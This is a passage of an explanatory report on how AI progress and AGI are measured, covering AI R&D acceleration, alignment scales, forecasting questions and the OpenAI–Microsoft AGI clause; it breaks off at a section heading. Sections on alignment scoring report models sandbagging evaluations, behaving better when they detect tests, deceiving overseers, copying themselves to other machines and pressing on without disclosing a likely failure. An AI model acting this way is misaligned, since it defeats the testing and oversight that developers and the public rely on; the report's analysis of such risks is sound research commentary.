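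The effect on researchers' overall productivity is much less certain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the model sped up their labour by only about 1.55 times. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

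*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that even an accurate figure for researchers wouldn't equal the acceleration in AI progress, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. In the policy's example, reaching a factor of 81 while compute still grows threefold requires algorithms to contribute a factor of 27, or three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic.

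Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). If experimental compute doesn't change, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour. The table applies this to several estimates, using the policy's example for the last column:

| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
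|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times (staff survey, March 2026) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (informal staff reports, late 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra thinks the research speed-up needed to double overall progress is now about 10 times, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. METR guessed in its July note that about 3.5 times would be enough. By Cotra's formula, 3.5 times would speed up overall progress only 1.4 times, so the answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested well.

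METR's autumn study avoided this conversion by looking at how fast the models themselves had improved. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results:

| Estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
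|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's own figures may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

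The index combines scores from many benchmarks. Saying that it rises "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down. Numbered levels have the same problem when they are treated as equal steps. The width of the range in the third row shows how much such choices matter. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent ones raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace.

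METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But he notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

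Based on the study, research has probably accelerated substantially, but the study doesn't establish that the rate has doubled. It also measures the speedup at one company. The same model would speed up research less at a company with fewer chips or weaker researchers, so the result can't be used directly as the model's level of self-improvement.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's position changed within three months. In its public risk report in August 2026, it stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated a rate of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*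 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

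Cotra had already concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had crossed the line, but the central figures fall short of it. The policy requires progress to be double both the earlier rate and the rate Anthropic could have expected without AI. If progress rose from a rate of 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. Progress would then be 1.9 times the earlier rate and about 1.6 times the rate without AI. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is large enough to reverse this result.

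Acting on a forecast gives a company time to improve its security and monitoring before the dangerous ability arrives. But the company both makes the forecast and decides whether it has met the threshold. For a public scale, a developer would need to publish the forecast with a date and a number, so that others could later check whether progress had doubled.

### A system improving itself unaided

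In full self-improvement, often called recursive self-improvement, an AI would design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that AI had not reached this point, and that people were still much better at choosing goals and deciding which results to trust.

Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to testing this than a count of lines of code does. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the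 solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The other experiment tested research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show progress between models, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

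A direct test would have an AI and a human team each build a new model with the same data, chips and budget, then compare the models. The AI would have to choose its experiments, repair any failed training runs and decide when the model was finished, all without help. To show that the improvement could continue, the model it built would then have to build a better one under the same conditions. Nobody has reported such a result for a frontier model.

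## Scales that include alignment or trustworthiness

Most general scales grade a system's abilities and leave out how it tends to behave. Companies' thresholds for AI research also depend only on how much work an AI can do and how fast it drives progress, even though an AI that could build its own successor would be far more dangerous if it acted against its developers' wishes. Two Chinese proposals are exceptions. The Tong test grades a system's values alongside its abilities, and the "AI-45° Law" comes with five levels of trustworthiness.

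### Should a misaligned system get a lower level?

Burnell and colleagues exclude propensities from Google DeepMind's ten faculties. Their examples include how willing a system is to take risks, how well it is aligned with human values and how it treats people. They consider this information critical for deciding whether to release a system, but want separate tools to measure it.

Rating capability separately from alignment makes dangerous systems easier to identify. If a scale took points off for bad behaviour, a model that was skilled enough to design a pathogen and would help anyone who asked could rank below a weaker, well-behaved model. A regulator who took a low level to mean low risk would then treat the more dangerous model as the safer one. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks at their two highest levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive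 them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If those levels required alignment, no such system could reach them, and the levels could not be used to warn about this risk.

One argument for including alignment is that it depends on a system's abilities. Morris and colleagues want tests of general intelligence to check whether a system asks for help when it needs it, which requires it to predict how well it will do a task and judge afterwards how well it did. They also want the system to model its users accurately. A system that misjudges what people want can do the wrong thing even if its developers carefully trained it to be helpful.

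These abilities are necessary for alignment but don't guarantee it. Confidence tricksters, for example, are good at working out what people think. A model may correctly estimate that it has a 10% chance of success and still carry on without telling anyone. A tester could check the model's ability by asking for its estimate, but to check its propensity to act on that estimate, the tester would have to set an impossible task and see whether the model stops.

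Autonomy provides a stronger argument for including alignment, but it supports making alignment a condition for letting a system act alone rather than for its capability level. The highest of Google DeepMind's autonomy levels presupposes that a system acts in line with human wishes without constant oversight, and skill alone does not ensure this. If alignment were a condition only for acting alone, a company could report that it has an Exceptional AGI but uses it only as a consultant because it failed the alignment tests.

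Measurements don't separate abilities from propensities perfectly, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals on Humanity's First Exam showed.

### The Tong test

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) grades values for a different reason. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) A household robot's makers can't write instructions for every situation it will meet, such as a baby crying on the floor, a banknote lying beside spilled coffee, or a small child asking for sharp scissors. The robot therefore has to set its own tasks, and its values determine which tasks it sets. On this view, a system without values isn't general, because it can only wait for orders. That seems too strong, since a robot that did any chore on request and nothing otherwise would still have very broad abilities.

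The test takes place in a simulated world with objects and people. Peng and colleagues define a task as a starting state and a target state:

T = (φ<sub>initial</sub>, φ<sub>target</sub>), where φ = {s | f<sub>i</sub>(s) = t<sub>i</sub>, i = 1, …, k}

Each target φ is the set of all states s in which k chosen features f<sub>i</sub> have the required values t<sub>i</sub>. If the task is to fill a cup, φ contains every arrangement of the room in which the cup is full. In an ability test, the tester tells the system the target. In a value test, the tester gives no clear goal and watches what the system does. For instance, the tester records whether the system moves a cup that is dangerously close to the edge of a table.

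The scale has six dimensions, each with five levels. Five dimensions cover abilities (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning), and the sixth covers values, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. A single task can involve several dimensions. For example, cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. A system's level in each dimension is that of the hardest task it completes, and the six levels are reported separately so that high ability levels can't obscure a low values level, or the reverse.

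The hardest-task rule suits abilities much better than values. One correct solution to a hard equation is good evidence that a system can solve such equations. But a system that once completes a high-level value task, such as dividing food fairly among a group, may still hand scissors to a child, so a scale designer would do better to judge values by the worst result.

The cup test also mixes values with abilities. A system that leaves the cup alone may not have seen it, may not have worked out that it could fall, or may be unable to grip it. A tester could check for these problems by asking the system to make the table safe. If it moves the cup only when asked, it has the ability but lacks the propensity.

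Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the ability half of the scheme in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*. They had 17 models control a virtual child in a simulated home and tested them on eight kinds of household task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 24.53 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 69 for choosing gifts but under 4 for building with blocks. They called their evaluation "ability-oriented" and did not score values.

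A second study, *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), compared four older models with children. It used 333 valid questionnaires from parents of three- to six-year-olds, covering 124 behaviours. One item concerned values, asking whether the child would warn a parent carrying a pile of books about a puddle on the floor. The models were given eight tasks but were not graded separately on values. On seven of the tasks, they did clearly worse than six-year-olds.

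That comparison is weak, because the children's scores are their parents' opinions, while researchers marked the models' performance in a simulator. The marking also seems unstable. Some of the four models scored above 50 for packing a suitcase, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the nearest versions of the other two all scored below 9. The scheme itself is also open to doubt, because values didn't show up as a separate dimension, at least in these children. A factor analysis of the questionnaires sorted the behaviours into reasoning, movement and social interaction, and put comforting someone unprompted in the social group.

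The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which runs the test, lists value as one of six dimensions in *General Testing* and describes an in-house dataset for measuring it. Its public leaderboard ranks models only on the household tasks. *TongSIM* (2025), which introduces the simulator, comes closest to a result on values. It reports that AI agents were poor at following social norms. BIGAI also builds its own agent. In *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, a news report on the March launch of the agent's third version, 何 (2026) says it has the mental level of a five- or six-year-old and consistent values, but gives no scores. Goertzel told Mindplex, in *The Tong test for AGI*, that standard tests of this kind are "useful tools to play with" and not definitive measuring devices.

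### The AI-45° Law and its ladder

In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argue that AI capability and safety should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, this gives a line at 45°. They think that current AI is far below the line. A later paper, *R²AI* (2025), adds that short departures are tolerable, but that staying below the line risks catastrophe and rising above it may hold back innovation.

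An angle is meaningful only if both axes use comparable units, which capability and safety lack. Suppose a new model raises a capability score from 60 to 80 and its share of safe answers from 90% to 99%. Safety has gained 9 points and capability 20, which gives an angle of 24°. But the share of unsafe answers has fallen tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If the safety axis awarded 10 points each time that share halved, safety would gain 33 points and the angle would be 59°. The choice of safety measure therefore determines whether the model's progress is classed as too dangerous or too cautious.

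Shanghai AI Lab has plotted a real model on such a graph. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that improved on its starting point by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on general ones. Treating these percentages as distances on the graph gives an angle of about 74°. A steep path makes sense for a model that began below the line, but nobody has established how far below it this one was.

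Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness:

| Level | What people could trust the system to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | take in information accurately and without bias |
| 2. Reasoning | reason in steps that people can follow and check |
| 3. Decision-making | act on its surroundings in line with human values, and explain why |
| 4. Autonomy | monitor and correct itself while working alone |
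| 5. Collaboration | work with people and other AIs, and settle conflicts between their values |

The levels are based on a "causal ladder" of three layers of safety technique, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. In the bottom layer, developers train a model on examples of good answers. In the middle layer, people intervene, for example by rating the model's answers or altering its internal workings. In the top layer, the model reflects on its own decisions and on what would have happened had it chosen differently. Higher levels of trustworthiness depend more on the top layer.

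Yang and colleagues placed Llama and Qwen models at level 1. They put OpenAI's o1-preview at level 2 because its reasoning included a preliminary check against safety policies. They made these placements by judgement, without a test or pass mark, and left validation to future work. Because o1-preview's placement depended on having a check, regardless of whether it worked, a model whose check failed half the time could qualify on the same grounds. Morris and colleagues' rule that a definition should concern what a system does, rather than how it does it, would exclude this kind of evidence.

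The levels also describe the kind of work people would trust a system with, not how far they could trust it. A medical chatbot that never gave harmful advice would stay at level 2 if it only reasoned and answered. A robot might reach level 3, but the definition doesn't specify how many bad decisions it may make.

Shanghai AI Lab used the law but not the five levels when it assessed other companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts 18 models into zones for each type of risk. Green allows routine release with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and restricted release, and red means suspending development or release. No model was in a red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were yellow for deception and for copying themselves to other machines. All were green for cyberattacks.

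The zones are more useful than the ladder because each one is tied to an action the developer should take. They combine abilities, such as hacking, with propensities, such as deception, so a model can move towards the red zone just by becoming more skilled. Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update also examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. An alignment grade may therefore become outdated after release, even if the developer doesn't change the model.

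### Why alignment is harder to score than performance

Burnell and colleagues think that testers can compare an AI system's propensities with a human baseline. Researchers could measure how often people lie or take risks in a given situation, but that wouldn't establish how honest or cautious a system should be. A chatbot more honest than half of all adults might still be unacceptable to the millions who rely on it. More of a propensity isn't always better, either. A system with the greatest possible caution would refuse every request, so SafeWork-R1's developers trained their automated safety judge to recognise unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers.

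People also disagree about which values a system should have. *A benchmark for evaluating agent values* presents 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, drawn from 28 value systems with 332 dimensions in total. It also shows that GPT-5.4's priorities are different when it acts as an agent than when it only answers questions. An alignment grade therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, as a score on ARC-AGI-3 does.

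Rare failures matter much more for alignment than for most kinds of performance. A model that gets 99.7% of exam questions right is excellent. One that behaves well in 99.7% of conversations would misbehave 3,000 times a day if it had a million conversations. Ruling this out takes a great many tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a single failure, its true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as:

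1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

At 95% confidence, a model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. The 2026 study of household tasks ran each task ten times per model. If a model passed a value test in all ten runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Running millions of tests requires an automated judge, and such judges make mistakes. The SafeWork-R1 team trained one to decide whether answers fit desired values. It averaged 88.2% across the team's tests, more than 11 points better than the best proprietary model. Suppose a judge is right that often about both good and bad answers, and a system gives 10 bad answers in 10,000. The judge would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 1,180 good ones. The error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower, because the team chose hard cases for its tests, but it would have to be more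 than 100 times lower for most of the flagged answers to be bad.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for deception included sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation to avoid further oversight. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception. This is a reason not to take good behaviour in a test at face value, though it doesn't show how often models sandbag in practice.

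Running more tests doesn't correct for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. If a model recognises 90% of tests, never misbehaves when it does, and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2% however many tests they run. A high score for ability is harder to fake than a high score for alignment, because a model can hide its ability to prove a theorem but can't produce a valid proof without having that ability.

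Peng and colleagues would generate new scenes for every test, which stops a system from memorising them but doesn't hide that it is being tested. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the instructions called the dining table "BP_DiningTable_06_C_0", a label no real home would have.

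## Lists of feats used in forecasts, bets and contracts

A list of feats names some things an AI must do and how many of them it has to manage, so nobody needs a sample of adults or a weighted average to reach a verdict. An AI can't finish a video game without being able to play it, whereas it may behave well only because it recognises a test. The pass mark matters as much as the choice of feats. A system that has to do everything on the list can't pass until it manages the last feat, while one that needs only eight out of ten can pass without the two hardest.

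### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one. A single system has to pass four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical graduate:

| Test | Pass mark | Model said to have passed |
|---|---|---|
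| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Common sense | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics | the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| Game playing | exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | none |

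In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind. Winograd questions require a system to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano. The SAT is an exam for applicants to American universities.

The last column comes from a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, as reported in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick applies a looser standard than the question, because he credits three models with passing one test each, while the question requires a single system that can also explain its answers and describe its progress in the game. The leading models of late 2026 could probably pass the first three tests, but the question's detailed conditions might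 still disqualify them. The question allows no more than nine SAT exams in a system's training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. A judge in the Turing test could also identify most commercial chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse, though a refusal would show a propensity rather than a lack of ability.

The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game from the 1980s. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, cost $571, so Astra might well be able to explore Montezuma's 24 rooms too. But someone has to demonstrate this under the question's rules, and AI companies have little to gain from doing so. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in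 spirit" since 2020 and attributes the delay to the game. Passing this test might not mean much, because a developer could meet the criteria by training one model on all four tasks without making it better at anything else.

The forecasts reflect this problem. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the first three dates for the weak question, and Metaculus's pages give the rest.

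| When people made the forecast | Weak AGI | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About two years later | October 2042 | |
| About a year after that | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | 2026 | |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

During 2025, the forecast date for weak AGI slipped by about a year even though AI was improving quickly. Forecasters had presumably noticed that they were predicting when someone would beat an Atari game rather than when AI would become general. The uncertainty was also large in mid-2026, when the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weak AGI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for full AGI.

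The full question replaces all four tests with harder ones. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can exchange images and audio with it as well as text
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad exam that Hendrycks and other researchers compiled
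- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt.

Models that do research-level mathematics should find the last two fairly easy, though one subject with badly written questions could keep a good model below 75%. Assembling the model car is probably the hardest item. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have Claude control a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes, failing only to reposition a ball. This is rapid progress, but steering a robot is much less delicate work than assembling a model car.

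Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, can resolve without a system building the car. It also accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The company with the most to gain from announcing AGI could therefore settle the question itself, if others found its statement credible.

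### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They adapted the tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals and left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robot hardware. They think ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require an expert, and four would challenge the most capable people alive.

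A panel of judges will decide the bet. Until then, the status of each task is a matter of opinion, and the right-hand column gives estimates based on evidence up to late 2026.

| Task | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | probably close, though models still make visual mistakes |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | probably feasible |
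| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | probably feasible with internet search |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | strong |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | probably feasible, since software can check that a case exists |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free" |
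| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | doubtful, and partly a matter of taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | doubtful, for the same reason |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | strong if mathematics counts |
| 10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | strong |

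ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence on the fourth task because its games were new to Astra, though they were small. *Portal* is a full-sized game, but Astra's training data probably included information about it, and Astra took a day to finish it.

For the sixth task, Clark's newsletter covers AI systems that complete week-long programming projects, but a useful program can still contain bugs. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, a 10,000-line program would be bug-free only 37% of the time. Few professional programmers could reliably write a program of that length without bugs.

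In 2024, the ninth task looked the furthest from being achieved. Huxiu reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems, one of them unsolved since 1999, and published 249 pages of work with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI later disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, and that it came from an internal model more capable than Astra, so it isn't evidence about Astra. That distinction matters less for the bet, which allows more than one system but not ten completely separate ones. The judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical result can be "Nobel-caliber" when there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and how much the researchers contributed.

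OpenAI reported using Astra to formalise and verify the proposed proof, which is the kind of work the tenth task requires. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system must successfully formalise the proofs in all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Brundage can win even if AI fails every literary task, because the first six tasks and the last two make up the eight he needs. AI would then have to complete all eight, so the bet could depend on whether the judges accept code with a few bugs.

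If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% confident (20,000/22,000) to take Brundage's side. But both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

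The bet's judges decide whether a task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task doesn't count as failed just because nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem that has kept the weak AGI question open. The limit on resources also discourages a company from building an expensive system for one task. However, both sides have to trust the judges' estimate of what an AI could have done.

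### How far the bar can move

In 2022 a blogger called Yitz collected definitions of AGI that people could mostly test and gave each one a name. The list includes versions of both Metaculus questions. A selection shows how widely the definitions differ:

| Name | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Nano AGI | beat random guessing on an online multiple-choice test it wasn't trained on |
| Yitzian AGI | match the average person on at least two tests designed for people |
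| Truck AGI | drive a truck across the United States from coast to coast |
| Lawyer AGI | beat a human lawyer in a court case that could go either way |
| Book AGI | turn a prompt of one paragraph or less into a bestseller of at least 200 pages |
| Lisy-Dusanian AGI | be able to replace people in more than half of all jobs |
| Hyperhuman AGI | do anything that any human can do with a computer |
| Impossible AGI | nothing, because no machine will ever qualify |

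Language models passed the first of these tests years ago, and no system could pass the last. Someone who says "AGI" without naming a test could mean almost any level of ability between them.

Yitz objected to the list because the vast majority of people would fail almost every test on it except Turing's. A definition of general intelligence that excludes most humans is too narrow. The weak Metaculus question has the same flaw. Its tests are supposed to be easy for a typical graduate, but one requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three quarters of the students who take the exam don't reach. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list look more like superintelligence than AGI.

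Feats make poor requirements for general intelligence. Someone who has never written a bestseller can still learn to cook, keep accounts and look after a child, so we can infer little about how general a mind is from its failure to pass Book AGI. Feats work better as evidence. An AI that passed eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks would almost certainly be very general, though one that passed only five might be general too.

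### Why feats go out of date

A single feat is a poor test of generality because a narrow system may manage it. A self-driving truck could cross the United States without being able to hold a conversation. Adding more feats helps, but once a list is public, developers can train for everything on it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Developers could also train for Marcus's own ten tasks, which is one reason the judges may also consider how general the successful systems are.

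The wording of a forecast can make it hard to score even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a prediction its writer made in January, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, she thought she had clearly been wrong, but the answer was more ambiguous when she scored the prediction. An AI can prove a theorem good enough for such a journal without anyone submitting it, and a paper can appear there with an unclear division of credit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

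Vaguer wording also causes problems. The prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached. One trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased, and asked for a proper definition. Another bet against it because of the definition on Metaculus, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

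The main argument for fixed feats is that they stop people from changing the standard once they know the result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress. This included Todd himself, whose published figures for the end of 2026 were too low. Without those figures, he could have remembered his forecast as better than it was.

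People can still switch from one fixed list to another. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because Marcus helped write "A Definition of AGI" but cited the ten tasks in response to claims about Astra. Marcus published the tasks ten months before that definition, so the dates don't suggest that he invented a harder test for the occasion. But someone who has endorsed two standards, or a company that wants to announce AGI, can still choose between them after seeing the results.

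Small changes to a list may be unavoidable. Marcus and Brundage softened the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, and added the comparison with *New York Times* obituaries to clarify the third task. They made both changes publicly, so readers can judge whether the bet became easier or harder.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Arguments over wording matter more when a contract depends on them. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence to "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology that followed. Huxiu describes the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, since a technology meant to benefit all of humanity would be too important to belong to one company.

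OpenAI's charter definition was too vague to settle when that had happened. In Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the trigger changes several times:

| Date | What would end Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI |
| 2023 | systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, reportedly about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | a declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which an independent panel of experts would have to verify |
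| April 2026 | a fixed date |

The profit test had the advantage of a numerical threshold, but it measured business success more than intelligence. Even a highly capable AI might never earn $100 billion if competitors drove down prices. The reported wording also referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to estimate that ability before the profits were earned. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the estimate.

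The expert panel would have stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had achieved AGI. The 2025 agreement also limited the stakes, because Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never verified AGI. But the panel would still have needed a standard. Its members could have agreed on all of Astra's test results but disagreed about whether 62.7% or 99.9% was the relevant score on ARC-AGI-3, or whether an AGI needs long-term memory.

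In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they removed the trigger. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and Willison both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

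OpenAI said the new terms offered greater predictability. The companies may have had other commercial reasons, since the same amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Even so, a date has two advantages that "AGI" lacked: both sides can tell when it has been reached, and neither controls the answer. A level needs both before it can carry legal force.

A contract or law would be much easier to enforce if it named a test, its version, the harness, the required score and an independent tester. For example, it could take effect when a system scores 90% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. However, the test would not measure general intelligence as a whole, and developers would have a financial reason to train for it or avoid it. The parties would also need a procedure for replacing the test once it became saturated, which could reopen the argument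 about what AGI means.

By September 2026, OpenAI could talk about AGI without affecting Microsoft's licence. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

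## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, had both announced that AGI was here. Neither supported the claim by naming a test that Astra had passed.

### What Brockman and Huang said

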